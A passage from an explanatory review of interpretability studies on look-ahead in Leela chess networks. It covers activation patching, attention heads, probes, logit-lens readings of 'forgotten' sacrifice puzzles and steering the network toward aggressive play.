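The same intervention had a weaker effect in most of the other puzzles. Other heads may carry similar information there, or the network may not need it. Jenner said in a podcast interview (Filan 2024, *38.3*) that the study's interventions tend to have large effects where they have any, but that some puzzles show none. The researchers looked at some of those puzzles and could usually think of a reason for the missing effect, though Jenner accepted that readers need not find this convincing.

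The value network gives similar results, as expected from its shared layers. Disabling L12H12 lowered the log-odds of a predicted win by 0.49, so the information this head carries affects the network's evaluation of the position as well as its choice of move.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

L12H12 carries information from the later move to the earlier one. Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that compute the later move's consequences. They inspected attention entries in random positions and found 22 heads in which squares mostly attend to squares a knight's move away, along with 27 such heads for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. They call these piece-movement heads.

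If the third ply brings a rook to h4, the network could use the rook heads to work out which squares a rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers zeroed every attention entry in the rook heads that carries information from the rook's target square to other squares, except the entry to the square the rook comes from. The network could then still connect the rook with its target square, but had less access to the consequences of the move. For a knight or bishop move, they did the same with the knight or bishop heads.

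This test used only puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third ply, so that that move would have further consequences to work out. That excludes the g6 puzzle, which ends in mate on h4. In 60 percent of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Using the heads for other kinds of piece, or a random square, had little effect.

The 60 percent result is not directly comparable with the 10 percent for L12H12, because for a rook move this test removes about 1,800 entries spread through the whole network, while the L12H12 test removes one. The random square is also a rather weak comparison. The target of a winning move is often close to the enemy king or valuable pieces, so it probably affects the output more than a random square does, even in a network that doesn't look ahead. A better comparison would be another square in the same area that the moving piece could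 reach but that plays no part in the solution.

### Reading the rook's move from the network

These interventions indicate that the third ply's target square matters, but they don't establish that the network has identified the third ply itself. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the move.

They modeled the probe on L12H12. Given g6 as the first ply's target, it assigns each square y the score

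s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6),

where h_y and h_g6 are the 768 numbers on the two squares, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each list to 32 numbers. The same formula that turns attention scores into proportions then turns these scores into probabilities. The square with the highest score is the prediction for where the third ply will land. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece will come from.

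The researchers trained the probe on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it identified the third ply's target square 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a copy of T82 with random weights. That is higher than the less than 2 percent expected from guessing randomly among 64 squares, because even a random network passes on some information about where the pieces stand, which narrows down the possible moves.

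The comparison with the random network rules out the possibility that the probe learned to solve the puzzles by itself. T82's training must have made the third ply much easier to read, but the network might not use that information. T82 might compute which squares are weak or well placed for a rook, and the probe might combine these facts into a move that the network itself never represents.

The probe's results are much more convincing alongside the patching and zeroing experiments, because they all point to the same square and the same connection between two squares.

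A more direct experiment would use the probe to change the future move inside the network. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction found by the probe often hurt the network's play, but random changes did about as much damage. The researchers had not shown that inserting a different later move makes the network switch to a first move that prepares it. In the g6 puzzle, they would need to replace the rook's move to h4 with another move and find that the network switches to a different first move that makes the new later move possible.

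Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the analysis on the same network. They used the same selection rules, which left 23,601 solved puzzles, and their probe reached 90 percent. They built on the original code, so an error in it could affect both studies, but the results don't depend on one team's run. They found broadly the same pattern in puzzles that the network gets wrong.

### Why sacrifices give the clearest results

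The filter unintentionally favored puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move. These make up 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 percent before filtering, so they were about five and a half times as likely as the others to pass the filter. Jenner and colleagues explain that the player often sacrifices a piece, which the opponent then captures, and that the weak network may find these puzzles especially hard.

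The 83 percent figure only approximates the share of puzzles that involve a sacrifice. It counts even trades in which both plies land on the same square, such as when a rook takes a rook and a pawn takes back, and it misses sacrifices in which the opponent captures a piece on another square. Still, many of these puzzles probably involve a sacrifice, because the weak network removes most of the routine captures.

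All of the effects were weaker in the 17 percent of puzzles (about 3,800) where the two plies have different target squares, though most of the results were similar in kind. L12H12 was an exception. In these puzzles, zeroing its single entry had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together, and patching the whole head had much less effect. The clearest evidence for a link from a later move to an earlier one therefore comes mainly from puzzles in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

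When White's move and Black's reply both land on g6, it is also hard to tell which of the two moves explains why the head sends information there. The researchers could separate these possibilities only in puzzles where the two squares differ. In those puzzles, the link to the reply's square mattered even less than the link to the first move's square, so the head is more likely sending information to the first move's square.

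Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Sacrifices may be "inherently 'more interesting'" for the network, or some of the parts they found may specialize in sacrifices. A simpler explanation is that a sacrifice has little value apart from the later moves it allows. A quiet first move can get much of its probability from general merits, such as a better-placed piece, and would keep that part of its probability after an experimenter cuts its link to a later move. The knight move to g6 just loses a knight unless the rook can follow. If this explanation is right, the effects should grow with how much material the first move gives up, which one could check with the existing puzzles.

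The choice of puzzles also limits what the results imply about the slower sacrifices described earlier. The puzzles have an obvious reply, and their solutions usually contain only two moves by the player. In the drawn game from the DeepMind study, the network gave up a pawn and won one back 38 plies later. Finding the third ply of a forced line inside T82 makes it more plausible that a network can calculate a short sacrifice, but it provides no evidence that a network could calculate the pawn sacrifice in that game.

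### Look-ahead or a pattern several moves long

In the online discussion of the study, a commenter argued that a network could produce all these results by recognizing patterns. In training, it might first learn that moving the knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then add exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4, or when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

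A network like this would also need information about h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can go there. Patching h4 would therefore disrupt it just as it would disrupt a network that follows the moves. The commenter thinks the real difference is how well each network handles new combinations. A network that follows the moves should detect a blocking bishop even if no training game had one in this kind of position, whereas a network with a learned list of exceptions would miss it.

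Jenner and colleagues replied that there is no sharp boundary between a specific rule and a general procedure. A rule might apply only to these exact squares, or also to their mirror image on the other side of the board, or to any piece that lands on g6 while the h-pawn cannot safely capture it. The most general procedure would work for any piece and any square. Jenner placed T82 somewhere in the middle and cited the attention heads as the best evidence that it uses shared mechanisms. L12H12 connects the two target squares wherever they are on the board, which would be unlikely if the network kept a separate rule for each pattern.

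A result from Leela's newer BT4 network also suggests that some of the components are general. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* breaks that network's computation into features, which are directions in its internal values that often correspond to something recognizable. One feature is active on squares that an enemy rook guards along a rank. In the position where BT4 missed a mate in one, the researchers copied this feature onto h7, the square where the queen gives mate. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 percent, much as one would expect if a rook guarded the square. A network that tracks guarded squares in general would not need a separate exception for every piece that can spoil a mate. However, the test covers a single position and a mate in one, so it isn't evidence of looking ahead.

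The commenter also proposed training a network to choose moves and predict forced mates, but leaving one tactical theme out of the examples used for mate prediction. The network should still recognize mates of that type if it follows its own predicted moves and evaluates the final position, but not if it relies on patterns. Jenner expected the network to succeed for a narrow theme and was unsure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back row. Success would be only weak evidence that the network looks ahead, because the two outputs share most of the network, and a pattern learned for choosing moves could also help it predict mates.

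The objection is strong against the claim that T82 has a general method for calculating chess lines, but weaker against the claim that it looks ahead, which here requires only that computation about a particular future move affects the present choice. The experiments support this for many of the selected puzzles, however the network learned to do it. They don't show how well the computation works in unfamiliar positions. The Go network's ladder detector failed when the opening part of the staircase had an unusual length, and T82 might have similar gaps. The researchers chose altered copies that T82 handled correctly, so their data can't be used to estimate how often it misses an unusual defense.

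### How the network might use a later move

In a comment on the same discussion, Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles, though this was only an impression. Much of Leela's playing strength comes from making good decisions in ordinary positions, so the study doesn't establish how much looking ahead contributes to T82's rating. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that the network always does some of this computation, but that simpler rules often settle the choice of move first. If so, blocking the computation in those positions would do little harm, and the tests would not detect it.

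Even good evidence doesn't determine what procedure the network follows. It might start from a rook mate on h4 and look for a first move that makes it possible. Or it might start from several first moves, find a good follow-up to each and compare the results. Both procedures would store information about the rook at h4 and carry that information to g6.

Only the second procedure would be learned search, and the published experiments can't detect it because they follow a single line in each puzzle. However, Jenner told Filan about a small unpublished test. It used a few positions in which two first moves led to much the same mate. When the researchers disrupted one of the moves, the network still predicted a win. When they disrupted both, its evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined, as would be expected if the network represents that either move is enough to win. The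 researchers had no reliable way to find many such positions automatically, so they did not turn the test into a proper experiment.

The later paper *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports an example in which the look-ahead found in T82 also appears in BT4, and it traces a more complete chain of features leading to the move. Across 1,000 random positions, it finds that the features on a move's starting and target squares account for a growing share of the influence on that move in deeper layers, and for nearly all of it by the end of the network. This supports the guess that Leela's networks gather information about a move on those squares, although the output's design makes this likely for the current move anyway. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) extends the tests on T82 to the fifth and seventh plies and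 to alternative lines of play.

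## How many moves and alternatives the network considers

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and stopped at the third ply. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz used the same methods on the same network, T82, to test longer lines and positions with two good first moves.

### Sorting puzzles by target square

Head L12H12, which carries information from the third ply's target square back to the first ply's, mattered much less when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Averaging over all puzzles hides such differences, and longer lines allow many more of them. Cruz therefore labeled each puzzle by which plies land on the same square. The first target square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. In the g6 puzzle, the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on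 h4, so the label is 112.

| Label | Course of play |
|---|---|
| 111 | Both sides capture on a single square |
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves to another square |
| 122 | The opponent replies on a new square, and the player captures there |
| 123 | All three plies land on different squares |
| 11223 | The opponent captures two pieces in turn, each just after it has moved, and the fifth ply lands elsewhere |

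There are 5 possible labels for three plies, 52 for five and 877 for seven, though many of these rarely occur in chess. Cruz analysed only labels with at least 50 puzzles, and ignored the squares that pieces leave because patching those squares had almost no effect.

The five-ply puzzles came from Jenner and colleagues' filtered set. Seven-ply puzzles are rarer, so Cruz collected about 2,200 of them with a looser filter, which allowed puzzles where the weak comparison network gave the correct first move a probability of up to 20 percent. Simple patterns are therefore more likely to help with the seven-ply puzzles.

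### The fifth and seventh plies

In most groups of five-ply puzzles, patching the fifth ply's target square lowered the odds of the correct first move. The effect was strong in the 11223 group, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. In the 11233 puzzles, the fifth ply captures the piece that moved on the fourth. The network may not need to represent such a recapture separately, because the current board already shows which pieces guard the square.

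For the seventh ply, patching had a small effect in most groups. Cruz's probes became less accurate with each of the player's later moves. For the seventh ply, they were only slightly more accurate than probes on a network with random weights, whereas the original probe for the third ply was far more accurate than one on a random network. Cruz concluded that the seventh ply is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

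The paper describes this as looking "seven moves ahead", but it counts each side's turn as a move and includes the move the network is about to play, so the seventh move is the network's fourth turn. The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker than the evidence for the third, since a small patching effect could arise just because the square matters on the current board.

A network seems able to solve puzzles that run past the limit of its look-ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that the raw policy of BT4, a newer Leela network, solved 77.6 percent of mates in four, which take seven plies, and 70.7 percent of mates in five, which take nine. Miłosz and colleagues' lower figure for mates in five is still more than half. BT4 may look further ahead than T82. It may also choose many first moves correctly without representing the mate, and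 find the rest of the line as the mate gets closer.

### The same head at different points in a line

In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the fifth ply's target square to those of the first and third plies. Cruz proposed a general rule for any three consecutive plies that start with the player's move. Under this rule, the head responds strongly if the first two plies share a target square and the third has a different one, less if all three squares differ, and not at all if the last two share a square. The rule would apply to plies 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, and if several of these groups fit, the latest usually has the most influence.

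The strong case is typical of sacrifices. A head that responds to it at several points in a line is more general than a stored rule for one kind of first move. This is probably the study's best evidence that T82 reuses a mechanism for moves at different distances.

Puzzles labeled 12334 and 12344 don't follow the rule, and it holds only roughly for the seventh ply. Cruz also derived the rule from the same puzzles that support it, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

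Other heads matter in other types of puzzle. L12H12 has its largest effects in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in longer lines that don't. L12H17 also carries information from the square of the third ply to that of the first, but it has little effect in three-ply puzzles. In 122 and 123 puzzles, patching any single head made little difference. The network may spread the computation over many heads, or it may choose the move without looking ahead.

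L12H12 moves information from the fifth ply directly to the first. Because the head acts in a single layer, it gathers information about several later moves at the same time, rather than passing it from the fifth ply to the third and then to the first. Earlier layers might have worked out those moves in order, but the experiments don't show that they did.

### Positions with two good first moves

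To test whether T82 follows more than one line, Cruz searched about 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. After either move, the network had to give a single reply at least 70 percent, and then a single follow-up at least 70 percent. The first and third plies of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could end in mate. Only 609 positions qualified.

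For each position, Cruz made altered copies in which the first moves of both lines, A and B, were much less attractive, then patched one square at a time from the copy into the original. Patching the third ply's square in line B often raised the odds of the first move in line A, and vice versa. The network therefore seems to hold information about a later move in each line, including the line it does not choose.

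The network could produce this result by comparing the lines or by scoring them separately, because the policy network's probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.45 and all other moves share 0.10. If patching lowers B's score by 1 before the network converts scores into probabilities, B falls to 0.23 and A rises to 0.63, although A's own score hasn't changed. Cruz measured the change in log-odds, which combines changes in a move's own score with changes in the other moves' scores. Measuring the scores directly would show whether disturbing one line changes how the network scores the other.

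Cruz's results for head L12H12 favor separate scoring. The head linked each line's later square to that line's first square, with little connection between the lines, and Cruz concluded that the network processes them independently. The samples were small, though, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 positions in the four groups of the published patching results.

The results were less clear in a few handmade positions where two different first moves each led to mate in two. L12H12 also linked the later square of one line to the first square of the other. But T82 sometimes chose neither mate, so these links might be errors in unfamiliar positions rather than a useful comparison.

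In BT4, different candidate moves also depend on mostly separate computation. For each of the network's top two moves, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* identified the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. The two sets overlapped by 7 percent on average, or about 13 shared features. The overlap rose only to 8.4 percent when the two moves were close in probability. Where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same set by an average of 67.1 percent, but those in the other move's set by only 1.8 percent. This last comparison is weak evidence about close decisions, and the feature sets include everything that affects a move, not just future play.

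Separate scoring could still be a simple kind of learned search, because a tree search also scores each first move on its own line of play and then picks the best. But a tree search has to compare the opponent's replies to get each score, since a sacrifice that wins against one reply fails if another refutes it. Cruz's filter removed positions with competing replies, so the study can't show whether T82 makes this comparison.

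In the unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan, disturbing both of two winning moves lowered the network's evaluation by more than the two separate effects combined. The test avoids the problem of moves competing for probability, but a network that simply adds up the evidence from each move could produce the same result. If each winning move adds 3 to a score that would otherwise be −1, the usual conversion to a probability gives 99 percent with both moves, 88 percent with one and 27 percent with neither. The evaluation would then appear to use an "either move is enough" rule.

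### The case for pattern matching

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A skeptic can make a strong case from the study's own results.

The opponent's moves are the main difficulty for the idea that the network plays through a line move by move. A program that does this has to put each reply on the board before it can work out the next move. But patching a separate target square for the second or fourth ply, where the opponent moves, didn't have a large direct effect in any group of puzzles. Probes could read the replies from the network, but the fourth ply was harder to read than the fifth. That would be surprising if the network needed the fourth ply to find the fifth.

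A general procedure for playing out moves should also work in much the same way whether or not the opponent captures and whether or not the line ends in mate, but in T82 the important heads and the size of the effects change with both. The skeptic can explain this with many learned patterns, each several plies long, that mark squares where the player's pieces could do damage. Some patterns would be common enough to have a dedicated head, and two could combine to cover five plies. Patching the squares of later moves would disrupt these patterns too, as the commenter on the original study argued.

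Some of these points have reasonable answers. Jenner and colleagues pointed out, for the second ply, that suppressing the opponent's best reply shouldn't make the player's first move look worse. Patching one square at a time can also miss information that the network stores in several places. And the fifth ply could be easier to predict than the fourth if several replies allow the same final move.

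The opponent's options do seem to matter to BT4's choice in some positions. In the g6 puzzle, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* found features for the rook's attack on h4 that influence the knight move, alongside features for the black pawn's control of g6. In a harder position, BT4 gave a 42.7 percent probability to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that kept White's advantage. The features behind the move seemed to reflect a later queen check on f7 and a plausible reply by Black's queen. But the researchers interpreted these features by hand in individual positions, and a feature for control of a square may describe only the current board.

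The skeptical reading therefore remains plausible for the longer lines. Cruz's results add to the evidence that T82 uses information about its own later moves, clearly at the third ply and in some types of puzzle at the fifth, but they don't establish that it gets this information by playing the moves out.

No published study appears to have repeated the five-ply, seven-ply or two-line experiments on a newer Leela network. Sandmann and colleagues tested the additional heads that Cruz identified, but they used the same network, T82.

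### Tests that could settle the dispute

The two explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar defenses. Researchers could take sacrifices that T82 plays correctly and add a piece that refutes each one at the second, fourth or sixth ply. They would keep every altered position, including those the network gets wrong, and count how often each type of defense occurs in Leela's training games. If the network mainly relies on stored patterns, it should miss rare defenses even when the refutation comes early. If it plays out the moves, rarity should matter much less, and it should make more errors the later the refutation comes.

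Mészáros and colleagues' results suggest that such a test is practical. Their chess transformer reliably followed the rules in positions very unlike its training data, but only partly adapted its strategy to variants such as Horde, in which one side has many pawns instead of the usual pieces. If T82 is similar, and it misses a rare defense, the cause is probably not an error about how the defending piece moves.

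A test for learned search would need positions in which only one reply refutes a tempting sacrifice. Suppressing the network's information about that reply should make the sacrifice more likely, while suppressing a harmless reply should change little. Researchers would then need to confirm that the refutation affects the choice through the position it leads to, for example by disturbing the player's best follow-up to it. Disturbing the follow-up should not affect a network that only recognizes a warning sign on the current board.

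## Sacrifices found inside the network and then dropped

Jenner et al. and Cruz mostly studied positions in which T82 finds a good move. Its mistakes are also useful evidence, because it could miss a sacrifice either by failing to look ahead or by looking ahead and then choosing another move. Sandmann et al. therefore examined which move T82 prefers at each layer. In many of the puzzles it fails, the winning move is its top choice at some middle layer but not in its output. More than half of these puzzles involve a sacrifice.

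### Reading a move from each layer

T82's output stage turns the values from the last of its 15 layers into a probability for each legal move. The logit lens applies the same output stage to an earlier layer's values, which gives the probabilities the network would produce if it ended at that layer. Researchers first used the logit lens on language models, and *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) used a similar method on the Go program Leela Zero.

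Skipping layers takes some care in T82. In each layer, the part that passes information between squares and the part that processes them separately both update a square's numbers, written h, in the same way:

new h = Norm(2.34 × h + f).

Here f is the part's output, and Norm rescales the numbers to a standard size. To read layer 8, the researchers ran the network normally through layer 8, then set f to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. They also removed some constants that the later layers would have added. Keeping them would have changed the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

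The lens may still make the middle layers look weaker than they are, because training fitted the output stage only to the last layer. Some newer versions of the method train a translator for each layer, but these translators learn to reproduce the final output, so they would tend to hide the disagreements that the researchers wanted to find.

Sandmann and colleagues used the lens to make a raw policy from each layer, then played these policies against each other in a tournament with 200 different openings.

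| Layer | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 8 | 1030 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (the normal output) | 2268 |

The ratings rise slowly from layer 5 to layer 11, then by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers. The middle layers' rankings of the legal moves also have very little in common with the final ranking. Their output is therefore more like weak play that favors different moves than an early approximation of T82's choice.

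T82 solves the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6. At layer 4, the sacrifice has a probability of 0.1 percent, while a rook move that attacks the black queen has 69 percent. The sacrifice becomes the top move at layer 9, with 15 percent, and rises to 35 percent at layer 11 and 53 percent at layer 12. This timing fits the earlier patching results for h4 and head L12H12. At layer 13, a quiet pawn move gains and the sacrifice falls to 33 percent, but its probability recovers to 71 percent in the output.

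### A mate in two that the output misses

Sometimes the winning move in a puzzle is the network's top move at some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call such puzzles "forgotten".

In the main example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. Every other move leaves Black more than four points behind by Stockfish's evaluation. The table shows the probability, in percent, of the mating move, a losing queen capture and the three moves that end up most probable.

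| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (mates) | 45.7 | 51.8 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes on h2 (loses) | 23.8 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 13.3 |

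T82's raw policy would move the queen to c8 and lose. Yet when the researchers gave the network the position after the capture on f1, its value output put Black's probability of winning at 99.8 percent. For the position after the queen's move to c8, it put the probability of a loss at 98.9 percent.

The early layers are weak evidence that T82 found the mate. The capture on f1 is already the top move at layer 0, after a single exchange of information between squares, but the next three moves at that layer are also queen captures. A general preference for captures would explain all four. Layer 12 is stronger evidence. There the probability of the mating capture jumps to 88 percent and that of the losing capture on h2 drops from 23 to 3 percent, so something in that layer distinguishes a queen capture that works from one that doesn't.

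T82's output solves 88.6 percent of the 10,000 Lichess puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues also used. The published figures imply that about 450 of the remaining puzzles are forgotten and about 700 are never solved at any layer, so forgetting is involved in roughly two out of five failures. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes and training dates.

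### How often the forgotten move is a sacrifice

In this set, 57 percent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of the solved ones. T82 forgets about one in ten of the sacrifice puzzles it solves at some layer, but only about one in 35 of the others.

Sandmann and colleagues then collected a larger set of forgotten puzzles for their tests of look-ahead. They started with about 900,000 puzzles and again removed those that a weak network can solve easily. They also kept only puzzles in which T82 gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves were on the board. This left 8,648 puzzles in which T82 can continue correctly but doesn't play the first move.

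Sacrifices occur in 87.3 percent of the filtered puzzles. This figure is higher partly because the filter favors sacrifices, as it also did among Jenner and colleagues' solved puzzles, so the comparison between 57 and 26 percent is a better measure of the link. The correct first move is a capture in 78.0 percent of the filtered puzzles and a check in 76.9 percent. T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of them.

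The sound rook sacrifice mentioned earlier, which Leela's raw policy did not choose, is in this group. Its probability reached 88.0 percent at layer 10 but fell to 12.1 percent in the output, behind two quieter rook moves. Stockfish rates the position as about level after either of them, so this choice gave up a win without losing the game. In many other cases the policy gives up more, since about 46 percent of the filtered puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

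### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

The researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles to find out whether T82 still looks ahead in them. The results were similar but somewhat weaker. A probe identified the third ply with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Cutting the single link in L12H12 from the third ply's target square to the first ply's lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. In the mate-in-two example, this cut lowered the mating move's output probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, so some of the little probability that the move keeps comes from look-ahead.

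These tests show that look-ahead is present, but a middle layer could still favor the correct move for another reason, such as a bias toward checks. The researchers therefore cut the same link and read the network's choice at layer 13, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at that layer. The table gives the share of these puzzles in which the correct move no longer ranked first after the cut.

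| Attention entries removed | Correct move no longer on top (%) |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead link in L12H12 | 29.9 |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8 |
| The strongest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8 |
| The look-ahead links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4 |
| The strongest other entry in each of those two heads | 7.5 |

The correct move often led by only a small margin, so even the control cuts sometimes erased its lead. After allowing for that, look-ahead seems to have been necessary in at least a third of these puzzles. The share may be higher, since the same information can reach the first ply's square by other routes. But where the cuts made no difference, the middle layer may just have preferred a check or a capture that happened to be right. There is good evidence that the network worked out a sacrifice and then discarded it in some of the 8,648 puzzles, but not in all of them.

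Sandmann and colleagues traced much of the loss to the end of the network. After layer 13, the correct move ranks first in 43.7 percent of the filtered puzzles. In the last layer, the part that passes information between squares raises this to 63.4 percent. The part that processes each square separately then lowers it to zero, as the definition of a forgotten puzzle requires. This second part can only reweight the information already at each square, so it can't be following the line further and finding a refutation.

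### What the value output predicts

In 97.0 percent of the filtered puzzles, T82's value output gives the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chooses. Once an outside program has played the sacrifice on the board, the value output therefore usually rates it above the policy's choice, which helps explain why T82 solves more puzzles as a value-maximising player than as a raw policy.

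The two outputs agree about the puzzle position itself, however. Before the sacrifice, the value output gives an average win probability of only 21.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent in solved puzzles. After the correct move, its prediction rises to 75.6 percent. Before the capture on f1 in the mate-in-two example, it gives Black a 96.0 percent chance of losing.

This is awkward for the claim that T82 has already solved the puzzle internally. If it had established that the capture leads to mate, one might expect the value output to use that result too. Sandmann and colleagues answer that a position's value should equal the average value of the positions its moves lead to, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move:

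V(s) = Σ p(m) × V(position after m).

Calculating the right-hand side with T82's own probabilities gives an average winning chance of 23.0 percent, close to the 21.6 percent that the network predicts directly. The low value is therefore expected for a player that usually misses the sacrifice.

But T82 learned its values from games in which a search chose the moves, and that search would rarely have missed the sacrifice. Alternatively, the last layers may weaken the evidence for the sacrifice before either output can use it. The researchers used the lens only on the policy output. Reading the value output at layer 12 could help decide between the explanations, because a value that is high there and falls by layer 14 would mean the network had evaluated the position as winning and then lost that evaluation.

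### A late shift towards safe play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that T82 drops these sacrifices because its last layers favor safe moves. They measured this with the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine. These terms are separate formulas that its programmers wrote for features such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much each legal move changes a term, then averaged these changes, weighting each move by its probability at a given layer.

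Suppose a layer gives a 0.7 probability to a move that improves king safety by 0.20 points and a 0.3 probability to a move that worsens it by 0.30 points. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.05 points. If a later layer gives the first move a higher probability, its preference for king safety is stronger.

In 10,000 positions from games between computer programs, the early and middle layers put more weight on creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the layers put increasing weight on moves that protect the network's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

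That shift alone doesn't show that caution causes the forgetting. Playing strength rises by more than 1,100 points over the same layers, and stronger players generally take more notice of their opponents' threats. Stockfish's terms also describe only the board right after a move, so they can't distinguish a reckless attack from one that forces mate.

### Steering the network towards aggression

To test the cause more directly, the researchers changed T82's internal values while it was choosing a move. For each Stockfish term, they calculated the direction in which a small change to those values would most increase the output's preference for that term. They did this with positions from ordinary games, not puzzles. They then added a multiple of that direction to the values on all 64 squares at one layer, a technique called steering:

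new h = h + α × (average length of h) × v,

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. A negative α steers the network away from the feature.

The largest improvement came from a change at layer 13 that made T82 give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of the 10,000 puzzles that T82 solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. The researchers chose the strength of the change, α, on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, so the gain does not come from fitting α to the test puzzles. At the best strength, α = −0.5, T82 solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the filtered set of forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were also among the 10,000.

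Steering with other safety-related terms gave similar results. The score rose when the network put less weight on its own king's safety, more on its own threats, or more on the opponent's exposed king, though the first change helped only in the last layers. Steering in random directions had much less effect, so the improvement depends on the direction of steering and not just on disturbing the network.

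The researchers also steered T82 towards the opponent's exposed king at layer 2, and it then solved 92.1 percent of the puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles that it now solved, the probability of the correct move changed little through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in that move's log-odds appeared only in the last layer.

A possible simpler explanation is that steering pushes the network towards captures, checks and sacrifices. In the filtered set, 98.3 percent of solutions begin with one of these, so any such push should raise the score. The researchers found a moderate correlation between how well a term separates these moves from quiet ones and how well it works for steering. Three of the four safety terms worked clearly better than this correlation predicts, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better.

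Steering solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles among the 10,000, but also 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. The second group had no earlier top choice to restore, so steering must have made T82 more likely to choose forcing moves in general. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles still supports the researchers' account, although these puzzles may also be easier to recover because the correct move already has a higher probability.

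Given this experiment, a preference for safe-looking moves probably contributes to the forgetting. The experiment doesn't show which parts of the last layer implement this preference. The researchers ran their steering and look-ahead tests only on T82, so it is unknown whether the other Leela networks forget puzzles for the same reason.

### Why caution may be worth its cost

The sacrifice always works in these puzzles, so T82 can make a mistake by declining it but never by accepting it. A network that played every tempting sacrifice would do well on them and lose many ordinary games. The steering results cover only puzzles and include no rating for full games. Training BT4 on puzzle solutions made it much weaker in games, which is a reason to doubt that steering would help there.

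T82's last layer raises the network's rating in ordinary games from 1670 to 2268. At that gap, the layer-13 player would expect to score about three points in 100 games against the full network. Not all of the gain comes from caution, since the last layer also finds many good moves that layer 13 misses. But with a gain this large, it is hard to regard the layer as a fault that researchers should simply remove.

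Rejecting a sacrifice that looks promising can even be the right decision on the evidence available. Suppose that only 5 percent of the queen sacrifices a network considers in ordinary games are sound. Suppose also that its look-ahead approves 90 percent of the sound ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the unsound ones. After approval, the chance that the sacrifice is sound is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

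The network should usually decline the sacrifice. If half of the sacrifices were sound, as they might be in a puzzle collection, the same approval would mean a 90 percent chance of success. These numbers are invented, but they show how unreliable look-ahead combined with a sensible habit of declining sacrifices could produce forgotten puzzles. A player that could verify a mate in two with certainty would have no reason to rely on the habit, so the forgotten mates suggest that T82's look-ahead is not that reliable, or that its last layer cannot detect when it is.

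### What training would have asked for

T82 learned to match the visit shares of a search, and that search strongly favours the sacrifices that T82 drops. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search would avoid them by running it, with its original training settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct first move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. Training on these positions would have pushed T82 strongly towards the solution.

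The researchers also calculated the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the network's probabilities are closer to the search's visit shares.

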